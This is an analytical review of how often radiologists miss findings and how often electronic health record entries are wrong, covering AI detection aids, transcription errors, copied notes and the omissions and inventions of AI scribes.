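Scans also contain more images than they used to. Between 2007 and 2010, the number of images in British CT examinations rose by 49 to 75 percent, depending on the body part. Maskell, in *The practice of radiology needs to change*, points out that one person still reads the images once and issues the report, a routine that dates from when an examination had a few images and took a minute or two. CT makes some lesions easier to judge than flat film does, but it gives the reader far more to search. Wu and Wolfe see early signs that CT has shifted errors from decision towards search. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that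 affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer studies, agrees that decision errors are less common on CT, but finds that readers had usually looked at the lesions they missed.

Adamo and colleagues note that how often a target appears also affects whether people find it. In screening, nearly every doubtful shadow is harmless, so a radiologist who assumes the next one is harmless will usually be right, but this habit also makes it easier to dismiss the rare cancer. Experiments in which half the images are abnormal, like the one on fractures, may therefore underestimate how much readers miss in screening.

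Poor working conditions do not seem to cause most errors. Brady reports that shorter hours, less pressure to read quickly and fewer interruptions had a negligible effect on errors when researchers studied them. There may have been too few such studies to settle the matter, but their results are consistent with the small effect of fatigue in the fracture experiment.

### Why radiologists seldom learn what they missed

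A radiologist who overlooks a tumour has no reason to think anything went wrong. The diagnosis may come months later, from another doctor or at another hospital, and the radiologist can't learn from the mistake unless someone tells them about it. Remembering where they looked doesn't help much either. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked. Feedback from an eye tracker helped radiologists in a 1990 study of lung nodules, but later experiments with other kinds of search found little benefit.

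Hospitals try to give radiologists feedback through peer review, in which they check a sample of one another's reports. The recorded error rates are often far below the 3 to 5 percent that researchers give for daily work. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported 497 mistakes in 116,851 abdominal procedures, or 0.43 percent, and a rate of 0.62 percent for chest examinations. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports even lower major discrepancy rates, of 0.13 to 0.23 percent. These figures count only serious differences, which explains some of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because a rereading of abdominal CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital found major differences in about a quarter of them.

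Reviewers agree too readily with colleagues, and they also have reasons not to record the mistakes they find. Brady describes low participation in RADPEER, the American scoring scheme, and wide disagreement between reviewers about what score a mistake deserves. In 2014 the Royal College of Radiologists in Britain called such scoring unreliable and warned that it could encourage blame. Radiologists who expect blame are less likely to report mistakes, so a hospital with a low recorded error rate may just be bad at recording mistakes.

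### Is the error rate the same as in 1949?

Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State University, told RSNA that a radiologist from 1949 would not recognise the field today, "and yet the error rate is the same". He concludes that the cause is a human factor that better technology and knowledge do not change. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) states more cautiously that the prevalence of errors "does not appear to have changed" since researchers first estimated it in the 1960s.

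To test whether the error rate has stayed the same, researchers would have had to repeat one study every decade or so, with similar images, the same share of abnormal ones and the same way of deciding which readings were correct. The studies usually cited as evidence that it has were not done this way. Many of their results are close to 30 percent, but they measure different things. Garland's figure is a miss rate on abnormal chest films, while the Massachusetts General Hospital figure is how often radiologists disagreed with their own earlier CT reports.

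Brady also sees consistent error rates over 60 years, but the results in his table range from 2 to 90 percent. Some of those results could be used to argue that radiologists improved. In a 1981 study, radiologists had missed 40 percent of lung cancers on earlier chest films, compared with 19 percent in a 1999 study. The two teams chose their patients differently, so this isn't good evidence that radiologists became twice as good, but the evidence that nothing changed is no better.

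Chest radiographs allow the fairest comparison, and for them the recent evaluation by Plesner and others found a miss rate close to Garland's. The images and the definition of "abnormal" differ between the two studies, so the comparison could hide a real improvement.

The task has also become harder because better scanners show smaller lesions, which gives radiologists more to miss. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that readers found 12 to 74 percent of lung nodules on CT and 29 to 90 percent on chest radiographs. Although CT is the better test, the review suggests its figures are lower because the CT studies used smaller nodules. Suppose a radiograph shows 10 nodules and the radiologist reports seven, and a CT scan of the same lungs shows 30 and the radiologist reports 21. The miss rate is 30 percent both times, but the patient's doctor learns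 of three times as many nodules from the CT scan.

Even a constant error rate would not prove that the limit lies in the human brain. Brady describes continual pressure on radiology departments to increase speed and output. Hospitals may have used better equipment to get through more scans rather than to read each one more carefully, in which case the error rate partly reflects how much reading time they are willing to pay for. The evidence does support a weaker version of Bruno's claim, that radiologists still often miss visible disease despite seven decades of better machines.

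### Second readers and a checker for reports

Readers often miss different things, so an obvious remedy is to have two people read each image. Lysen found many reports from the 1950s that a second reading reduced missed abnormalities. Few hospitals adopted the practice, partly because they doubted it was feasible and partly because of disputes about radiologists' expertise. Maskell, a past president of the Royal College of Radiologists, wants second readings to be compulsory for some high-risk examinations, such as when doctors strongly suspect cancer, but admits that staff shortages have severely limited the practice. Staffing also varies widely between countries. In 2008, Denmark had 18.9 radiologists per 100,000 people and Ireland had 3.8.

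Software can check the text of a report much more cheaply. Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *RadCLARE*, trained a language model on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports and on deliberately corrupted versions. When a radiologist at their hospital in Wuhan submits a report, the program checks it for mistakes such as the wrong side of the body, the wrong unit or a prostate in a female patient, and displays a warning within seconds if it finds one. In the year before the hospital introduced the program, 4.19 percent of 571,264 finished reports contained such an error. In the following 16 months, 0.85 percent of 873,030 did.

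Nearly all of the errors behind the 4.19 percent figure were spelling mistakes, such as "left lung business" for "left lung upper lobe", two phrases that sound alike in Chinese. The figure is therefore not comparable to the usual error rate for radiologists, though the two look similar. Confusion between left and right fell from 0.06 to 0.02 percent of reports. The program doesn't look at the image, so it would pass a well-written report that misses a tumour. For labels, correcting the side or restoring a missing "no" could matter a great deal, while most spelling corrections would change little.

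The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Pan and colleagues could not check all the reports by hand, and they had no comparison group. In a sample of 1,000 earlier reports that they describe as random, experts found 506 errors, and the program detected 437 of them. Either that sample contained unusually many faulty reports or the 4.19 percent figure is far too low.

### AI as a second pair of eyes

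Finding missed lesions requires software that reads the image. Computer-aided detection, an older generation of such software, helped radiologists find more abnormalities in mammograms and CT scans, but Brady notes that it also led to more false alarms. Newer programs have had mixed results.

In 2026, Lemke and colleagues in Munich tested four commercial programs on chest radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients. As EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read every case once alone and once with each program, waiting 14 days between sessions. With the programs, three radiologists read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident. None of the programs consistently improved accuracy, and some radiologists were less accurate with certain programs for nodules and for fluid around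 the lung because of extra false positives.

The study's reference standard was the final clinical report and, for patients who had them, CT findings. If a program marked a real nodule that the original radiologist had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, the study would have counted the mark as a false positive. This may have hidden some benefit, but it is unlikely to explain all the false positives.

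Damar and Yaman (2026) avoided this problem in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* by choosing 920 emergency patients who had a CT scan within four hours of their radiograph. The program and an emergency physician made partly different mistakes. Combining their findings raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, because each added false alarms as well as correct findings. The comparison involved only one physician, who did not see the program's results while reading.

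Less experienced readers seem to gain the most from AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of senior trainees from 55.4 to 64.1 percent. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5 to 70.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* found that all six groups of readers, especially the junior ones, improved with AI on a set of 125 radiographs.

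Some researchers are building software to catch perceptual errors. RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* describes CoRaX, which follows the radiologist's gaze and compares it with the report. It corrected 21 percent of simulated misses in one test and 35 percent in another. Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Read*, present a program that detected 78 percent of missed abnormalities, but more than half of its alerts were wrong. They created the misses by randomly deleting abnormalities that radiologists had marked. Real misses are probably harder to catch, because at least one radiologist has already failed to see them.

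Studies in ordinary practice have found gains. *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that radiologists detected more brain aneurysms with AI. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) describes departments where AI used as a routine check caught dozens of liver lesions that radiologists had missed, leading to immediate changes in care. But a count of successes doesn't give the error rate or the number of false alarms. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, in an evaluation of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they used a commercial program to draft reports.

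In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do (Blackstone, 2026, *AI Reads First*). Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless radiologists working without AI had been missing cancers that were visible on the mammograms.

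Breast screening may suit AI better than general chest radiography because readers are looking for one disease. A biopsy can also confirm a suspected cancer, so a program is scored as correct when it finds a tumour that the radiologist missed. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that is testing whether AI can replace the second human reader. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

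## How often entries in electronic health records are wrong

Researchers can check some entries in a health record against an original source, such as the number a glucose meter displayed and stored, or the recording of a doctor's dictation. This is a firmer comparison than researchers usually have when they count radiologists' errors, where the only check is another radiologist's opinion. Published error rates for records still range from 0.14 percent to more than 40 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

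### Numbers typed by hand

*Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing* (Mays and Mathias, 2019) reports one of the cleanest measurements of this error rate. Glucose meters at 60 American outpatient clinics sent each reading to the EHR automatically, but the automatic entry did not name the doctor who had ordered the test. The clinics needed that name for billing, so staff typed the same reading into the record again. When laboratory staff discovered the duplication, they stopped it and compared the two sets of numbers.

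Of 6,930 pairs of blood glucose readings from 2015 to 2017, 260 (3.7 percent) did not match. In 37 of the 260, someone had typed a character that was not a digit, and the EHR had accepted it. Without those, the rate was 3.2 percent. Most of the wrong numbers were close to the right ones. Only 0.5 percent of all readings were off by more than 20 percent, which can happen when someone drops, adds or swaps a digit. In one case, a reading of 132 milligrams per decilitre (7.3 millimoles per litre) was entered as 13 (0.7 millimoles per litre), far below the 4.0 millimoles per litre that marks hypoglycaemia. The patient had no symptoms, and the doctor wrote in the chart that the number was probably a typing error.

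Mays and Mathias read the charts of all 74 cases with a large discrepancy or a stray character and found no apparent harm to any patient. But only one doctor had remarked on a discrepancy. In five other cases, the doctor had copied the wrong value into a note, so anyone who later checked the typed value against the note would have found a match.

The staff at these clinics knew that the meter's own reading would also appear in the record, which may have made them less careful, or more careful if they wanted to avoid a visible contradiction. Clinics are also calmer than hospital wards. Hazara and colleagues found that 13 percent of 4,391 glucose readings on the wards of a Melbourne hospital were wrong in the patients' charts, although nurses there wrote on paper instead of typing into an EHR. About 7 percent of the readings were off by at least 0.4 millimoles per litre, the team's threshold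 for a discrepancy that might matter. That is far higher than the 0.5 percent in the American clinics, but the two teams set very different thresholds for a serious error. A difference of 0.4 is only 5 percent of a reading of 8.0.

Mays and Mathias also list earlier results. One laboratory reported clerical errors in 1.14 percent of its test results, while staff at a children's clinic made mistakes in 10.2 percent of the immunisation data they copied by hand. Other studies found error rates of 3.2 percent for glucose readings on hospital wards and 8.8 percent for laboratory results in intensive care. A microbiology laboratory reported errors in 0.83 percent of keystrokes. At that rate, a three-digit number would be wrong about 2.5 percent of the time, so this laboratory's typists were probably not much better than the clinic staff.

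The clinic staff also flagged the results, and 73.9 percent of their flags differed from the ones the laboratory's software had assigned. Few of these differences were outright mistakes, because staff tended to choose "abnormal" where the software had chosen "high" or "low". Only 31 of 5,122 abnormal results had no flag. A researcher could use nearly all of the staff's flags to tell whether a result was abnormal, but far fewer to tell whether it was high.

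Some copying errors come from misunderstanding which value to record. *Hardware and software implementation of POCT1-A* describes an experiment on pigs in which two technicians copied 1,280 blood test values by hand and got 9.92 percent wrong. In nearly all of those errors, the technician had recorded the value as measured instead of the version corrected for the animal's temperature. Unlike a swapped digit, this kind of error recurs in the same measurements, so a model could reproduce it.

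### Dictated notes

Much of the text in a health record is dictated. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from two American health systems through three stages. Speech recognition software wrote a draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The team made its own transcripts as a reference standard, replaying the recordings at different speeds.

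The software's drafts contained 7.4 errors per 100 words. The transcriptionists reduced this to 0.4, and the signed notes had 0.3. Of the signed notes, 42.4 percent contained at least one error. The dictations averaged about 500 words, so 0.3 errors per 100 words comes to about 1.5 per note. If those errors had been spread at random, more than three-quarters of the notes would have had at least one, so the errors must have been concentrated in fewer notes.

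Most of the errors were harmless. Zhou and colleagues called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care. The signed notes contained 21 such errors, or about one per 5,200 words, and 7.8 percent of the notes had at least one. Some errors in the drafts reversed the meaning, as when the software added "no" to a sentence saying that a patient's bile duct was blocked. One signed note described a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass". Another omitted the instruction to take a strong painkiller only as needed.

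The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because in a sample that two people checked independently, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found. Doctors did not always review their notes closely either, since 16 signed notes still had the marks that transcriptionists leave in place of words they cannot make out. Because the method compares the note with the recording, it also misses errors in the dictation itself, such as a wrong dose that the note repeats.

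Many doctors now dictate straight into the record, with no transcriptionist to correct the draft. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested current software in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*. One person read 100 surgical case reports aloud, and eight systems transcribed the recordings. Depending on the system, between 30 and 68 percent of the unedited transcripts contained a clinically significant error, compared with 63.6 percent of the raw drafts in Zhou and colleagues' study. The newer recordings were shorter and made in a controlled setting, which should have made the task easier, so most of the eight systems do not look like a great advance by this measure.

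The system with the fewest errors passed its first draft to a language model for correction. The language model fixed 51 of the 89 significant errors and introduced four, including "malignant" where the speaker had said "malformation". It often left wrong numbers uncorrected, such as 6 percent for 60 percent, perhaps because either number made sense in the sentence.

Reviews of speech recognition can mix error rates measured in different units. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* gives word error rates of 7.4 percent for general dictation, 71 percent for emergency department notes, and 97 to 98 percent for nursing documentation. The 71 percent may instead be the share of notes with at least one error, because a note with seven in ten words wrong would be unreadable.

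### Times of events

The times of events in health records are also often less accurate than the numbers beside them. For *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026), two observers spent ten weeks in the operating rooms of an American children's hospital. They recorded the times of six events, from the patient's arrival to departure, and compared them with those nurses had entered in the EHR. They counted an entry as wrong if it was off by more than 60 seconds.

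Of 1,217 entries, 17.0 percent were wrong. Nurses were most accurate about the first incision (9.95 percent wrong) and least accurate about a check that staff carry out before the procedure begins (27.3 percent wrong). Bradley and colleagues had expected far fewer errors. A reference book on industrial reliability that they consulted puts the error rate for simple routine tasks at 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Mistakes by the two observers are unlikely to explain the gap, since they agreed more than 99 percent of the time when they watched the same 60 operations. The error rate varied widely by type of surgery, at 9.3 percent in gastroenterology and 33.9 percent in orthopaedics. Late charting also mattered, since times that nurses entered immediately were rarely wrong.

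Sixty seconds is a strict limit, and an entry that is off by 61 seconds counts the same toward the 17.0 percent as one that is off by half an hour. A researcher measuring how long operations last could ignore many of these errors, but they might matter to one who needs to know which of two events came first.

Hazara and colleagues found that 36 percent of the times recorded for glucose readings were off by more than five minutes. About 12 percent were off by more than 15 minutes, which is roughly how long rapid-acting insulin takes to start working. Only 13 percent of the glucose values in the same charts were wrong. Nurses could read the value from the meter, but if they filled in the chart later, they may have had to remember or estimate the time.

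### Facts copied into research databases

Some researchers use billing codes as labels, but others have someone read each patient's record and copy selected facts into a database. This is medical record abstraction, and its published error rates are higher than those for ordinary typing. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected 93 papers that reported how many database fields were wrong. After removing outliers, they calculated an average for each method:

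- 6.57 percent for abstraction from medical records
- 0.74 percent for software that scans paper forms
- 0.29 percent for one person typing from a completed form
- 0.14 percent for two people typing the same form independently, with a third settling any differences

The error rate for abstraction is more than twenty times the rate for typing, probably because an abstractor has to find and interpret a fact before copying it. An abstractor looking for the date of a diagnosis may find separate dates for the first suspicion, the biopsy and the letter to the patient's family doctor, while a typist with a completed form has only one date to copy.

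These averages are also old, since they come from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Garza and colleagues stopped at 2008 because research teams were moving to web-based data entry and seldom described their methods or error rates well enough to include. Individual results for abstraction range from 0.7 to 27.8 percent, so the 6.57 percent average is a poor guide to the error rate of any particular project. The average may also be too low even for its own period, because teams with high error rates had less reason to publish them.

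In more recent work by the same group, *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) trained abstractors at 30 sites for a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal, and had a sample of more than 200 cases rechecked as the work went on. The error rate was 1.04 percent when counted across all fields, but 2.57 percent when counted only across fields that contained data. Both figures are well below the historical average, although the project had no comparison group without the training.

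An abstraction error rate often leaves out mistakes that were already in the record. In some of the 93 papers, the medical record was the reference standard, so an abstractor who copied a false diagnosis would have been counted as correct. If 3.7 percent of the values in a record are wrong, and abstractors then miscopy 6.57 percent of all the values, about 10 percent of the values in the database will be wrong, assuming the two kinds of mistake are unrelated.

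### Why "3 to 10 percent" is not one quantity

The table sets the main rates side by side.

| Type of entry | Source | Error rate | Denominator | Reference standard | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose typed into an EHR, clinics | Mays and Mathias | 3.7 percent | Readings | The meter's automatic upload | 0.5 percent off by more than 20 percent |
| Glucose on paper charts, wards | Hazara and colleagues | 13 percent | Readings | The meter's automatic upload | 7 percent off by at least 0.4 mmol/L |
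| Signed dictated notes | Zhou and colleagues | 0.3 percent | Words | A new transcript of the recording | 0.02 percent clinically significant |
| The same signed notes | Zhou and colleagues | 42.4 percent | Notes | A new transcript of the recording | 7.8 percent with a clinically significant error |
| Times of operating-room events | Bradley and colleagues | 17.0 percent | Events | An observer in the room | Not graded; every error exceeds 60 seconds |
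| Abstraction from records | Garza and colleagues | 6.57 percent | Database fields | Varied, sometimes the record itself | Not graded |
| Typing from a form, one person | Garza and colleagues | 0.29 percent | Database fields | Varied | Not graded |
| Typing from a form, two people | Garza and colleagues | 0.14 percent | Database fields | Varied | Not graded |

Only two of the eight rates lie between 3 and 10 percent. Several of the older results for copied values do too, so the range fairly describes one group of studies, but it is not a general error rate for health records. An average of the rows would be meaningless, because wrong words, wrong notes and wrong times are different things to count. Even for a single type of entry, according to Garza and colleagues, counting rules can change the rate by a factor of two or more, for example because one team accepts a date that is a few days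 off and another requires an exact match.

Error rates can also be measured as the share of patients who find a mistake in their notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems who could read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1 percent said they had found a mistake, and 8.9 percent had found one they considered serious. The share who had found a mistake was 9.9 percent among patients who had read one note and 27.0 percent among those who had read at least four. Part of that rise would be expected if each additional note is another chance to find a mistake.

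Only 21.7 percent of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Nobody checked their claims against other evidence. But patients can notice errors that no meter or recording would reveal. One patient reported that their notes mentioned lung cancer, which they had never had, and others reported reading notes that belonged to someone else.

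A wrong entry can still produce the right label. If a researcher labels every glucose reading under 4.0 as hypoglycaemia, typing 7.8 instead of 7.3 doesn't change the label. The share of wrong labels in the American clinics would therefore be well below 3.7 percent. But if low readings are rare, even a few wrong labels can make up a large share of those that say "hypoglycaemia present", as with the invented radiographs.

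### What nobody wrote down

Most of these studies check whether existing entries are right, so they do not count missing information. Kharko, Hägglund and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and types of errors in the electronic health record*, distinguish errors of commission, where the record contains something false, from errors of omission, where it lacks something relevant. Their paper is a plan for a systematic review, and they note that earlier studies report error frequencies too inconsistently to pool the results.

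For *Lost in transcription – how accurately are we documenting the surgical ward round?* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 bedside discussions at two Australian hospitals and compared them with the notes that junior doctors wrote. The discussions included 1,230 points that senior clinicians judged likely to affect the patient's progress if left unrecorded. The notes recorded 67.6 percent of these points correctly and 4.1 percent incorrectly, and omitted 28.3 percent. In one case, the notes recorded that a patient denied nausea when she had said she still felt nauseous. A study that looked only for false statements would have reported an error rate of about 4 percent, in line with the usual range, and missed the omissions, which were about seven times as common.

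Notes from ordinary consultations also often fail to cover the problems patients raise. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and compared transcripts of the visits with the notes. Only 31 percent of the notes adequately covered the physical problems that patients raised, and 45 percent covered the psychological and social ones. But when the clinician raised a psychological or social issue first, 92 percent of the notes included it.

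The paper concludes that most of the issues patients raised were missing from the notes. That may overstate the problem, because the percentages are shares of notes, and reviewers marked a note as incomplete if it left out even one aspect of the visit. The sample is also small and comes from one health system. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss as an effect of the scoring, and Weiner and colleagues describe another study that supports the conclusion, in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits. Researchers identified 455 findings that the doctors had not documented and 181 that they had documented falsely.

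Nearly half of the notes in the Veterans Affairs study also contained information that reviewers could not find in the transcript. Some of it may have been true, since a transcript does not capture everything a clinician sees. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence of false entries, because trained observers watched nine trainee doctors in person during 180 emergency visits. The observers confirmed only 53.2 percent of the documented physical examinations that they could have verified. Audio recordings confirmed 38.5 percent of the body systems that doctors had documented asking about, or 54.2 percent when the standard phrase stating that all other systems were normal was excluded.

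The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 5 percent of the documented examinations of that region were unconfirmed by observers, compared with 82 percent of the documented ear, nose and throat examinations. A researcher who used such notes to find patients with healthy ears would rely partly on examinations that never took place.

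How far a record can be trusted depends on the kind of fact. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a comparison of records with audio recordings of consultations. The records captured 83 percent of blood pressure measurements but only 31 percent of the occasions when a doctor advised a patient about smoking. They almost never mentioned smoking advice that the doctor had not given. So a doctor almost certainly gave any smoking advice that the record mentions, but may also have given advice that it leaves out. A dataset that treats unmentioned items as absent would miss most of the smoking advice.

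Omissions are also harder to catch than false entries. Software can flag a glucose value of 13 or reject a letter in a number field, but it has no entry to check when nobody wrote a symptom down. Notes that AI scribes draft from the audio of a consultation have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that most of the errors in such notes were omissions.

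Missing entries are often not a random sample, which makes them more damaging. On the Melbourne wards, 7.4 percent of glucose readings never reached the chart, compared with 41 percent of readings for ketones, acids that can build up dangerously in people with diabetes. All 153 of the missing ketone results were normal. Nurses had probably tested patients with high glucose, seen a normal result and not recorded it. The charts therefore held only 225 of the 378 ketone results, including every abnormal one. In a dataset built from these charts, abnormal ketones would appear about 1.7 times as common as they were among all the tests.

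## Why record errors persist and spread

The Melbourne nurses who left normal ketone results out of the chart had little reason to add them later, because the omissions didn't affect the patient's treatment. Many errors in health records similarly persist because the person who could fix them is busy and loses nothing by leaving them. Other people then copy the errors into later notes.

### Typing and charting from memory

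Staff still enter some data by hand, partly because some devices are not connected to the record, and partly because the automatic entry may lack information the hospital needs, such as the doctor's name, which the American clinics needed for billing. In the operating rooms that Bradley and colleagues observed, nurses entered the time of each event by hand. The researchers suggest that ventilators and anaesthesia machines could supply some of these times, and that sensors could detect when a patient enters or leaves the room.

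The nurses had an average of 253 items to chart per operation, and they entered about half of the observed times late. Errors rose steeply as the delay grew.

| Delay before charting | Times wrong by more than 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 percent |
| 1 to 10 minutes | 26.9 percent |
| 11 to 20 minutes | 36.2 percent |
| More than 20 minutes | 38.4 percent |

Most of the increase came within the first 10 minutes. If about 590 of the 1,217 entries were prompt and 1.3 percent of those were wrong, the prompt entries contained about eight errors and the late ones the other 200 or so. A nurse who charts immediately can presumably accept the time on the screen.

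Delay may not be the whole cause of the errors, because nurses chart late when they are busy, and being busy could also make them less accurate. The final safety check before the incision doesn't fit the pattern well either, since nurses charted 81 percent of these checks late but got only 15 percent of the times wrong. Still, Bradley and colleagues doubt that charting fewer items would reduce errors much unless nurses also charted sooner.

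### Copied notes

An electronic record lets a doctor start today's note from a copy of yesterday's, so a statement may stay in the note after it stops being true. MacDonald's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses a hospital patient whose doctors recorded the same examination every day from day 5 to day 10, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs. A scan on day 13 showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck. A researcher using the doctors' notes to work out when he lost movement would have found six matching notes, all copies of one examination.

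Soon after the US Veterans Administration introduced electronic notes, reviewers found signs of copying in about 20 percent of 1,891 notes, with an average of one error per copied note. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplication in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted text as duplicated if a run of 10 words had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1 percent of all words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0 percent in notes from 2015 to 54.2 percent in notes from 2020.

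Duplicated text is often correct, and some of it, such as a patient's old heart operation, belongs in every summary. The count also includes standard phrases from templates and leaves out anything a doctor reworded. Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a reasonable response to badly designed software, which requires a new document for every visit and every author. With such software, copying is the main way to keep important facts where the next doctor will see them. But it also keeps mistakes in view, and a false diagnosis copied into 20 notes can look as if 20 people had confirmed it.

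The best evidence on errors in copied text comes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) report that copied text grew from 42 to 56 percent of trainee doctors' notes between 2017 and 2022, while text the trainees typed or dictated themselves fell from 18 to 9 percent. A reviewer then compared the copied passages in 173 notes with medication records, orders and radiology reports, and found 521 errors across 149 of the notes (86 percent). In 18 notes, the entire physical examination came from another author.

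Copying probably did not cause all 521 errors. About 61 percent were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and a doctor who typed the plan from scratch might have left that out too. Only one type of error, outdated statements, became more common as the share of copied text rose. That trend is stronger evidence against copying than the 86 percent figure. The notes contained 58 outdated statements, or about one for every three notes.

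### Payment, legal protection and corrections

Billing and legal requirements also influence how doctors document care, according to Steinkamp and colleagues. Bradley and colleagues cite research showing that anaesthetists often delayed their entries on purpose because they cared more about a coherent account that would protect them legally than about exact times. Errors in such a record can be hard to spot because its entries agree with one another.

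A mistake can stay in the record after someone notices it. The doctor who suspected that a glucose value of 13 was a typing error wrote this in the chart, but the 13 was evidently still in the record when Mays and Mathias compared the readings. A program that reads only the glucose field would treat it as a real result. Steinkamp and colleagues point out that users could not mark a statement as false, so a mistake copied enough times could become impossible to correct. Staff also report few of the problems they see. In an earlier study that Bradley and colleagues cite, staff reported only 2.6 percent of the surgical instrument errors that observers counted.

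In the survey by Bell and colleagues, about a fifth of patients found a mistake in their notes. Patients who find one usually depend on someone else to change it. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, patients described having to stand up for themselves to get an accurate account of their history. Even if a doctor agrees and corrects the latest note, the mistake may remain in older copies.

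### What AI scribes leave out and make up

AI scribes address several of these problems by leaving the doctor less to type and remember. According to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency department notes written with a scribe also contained less text copied from earlier notes, though the researchers did not check the notes' accuracy. Adoption has been fast. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs piloted scribes at about 10 medical centres in late 2025 and is expanding their use during 2026, with the aim of reaching every facility.

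Some of the software's mistakes are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors report that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for "plant care". Others are more plausible. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied.

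To count such errors, Fox and colleagues had an AI model search the 565 resulting notes for possible mistakes. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each one, a third settled disagreements, and 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. Two clinicians separately checked a total of 33 of these errors and confirmed 32. The scribes had no patient records, which probably increased the number of invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those lowers the rate to 24.8 percent.

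The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample of 115 notes and told one of the models to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent. The 31.3 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute.

How strictly checkers define an error also affects which type seems most common. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors, compared with 23 percent in their own audit. Their checkers confirmed 25 percent of the suspected inventions but only 6 percent of the suspected omissions. They often rejected a suspected omission because they judged the missing fact unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. The 23 percent figure may therefore greatly understate how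 much scribes omit.

Doctors who reviewed notes from their own consultations also found more omissions than inventions. In Taylor (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 California physicians who used an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 rated 356 of its drafts. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented content in 11.5 percent, and information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3 percent. In 5.3 percent of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

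In a larger set of 960 notes from the same pilot, the physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. They may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to fix, since they had no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts they rated. But the results do not link the edits to the errors, so they don't show how many faulty drafts entered the record unchanged.

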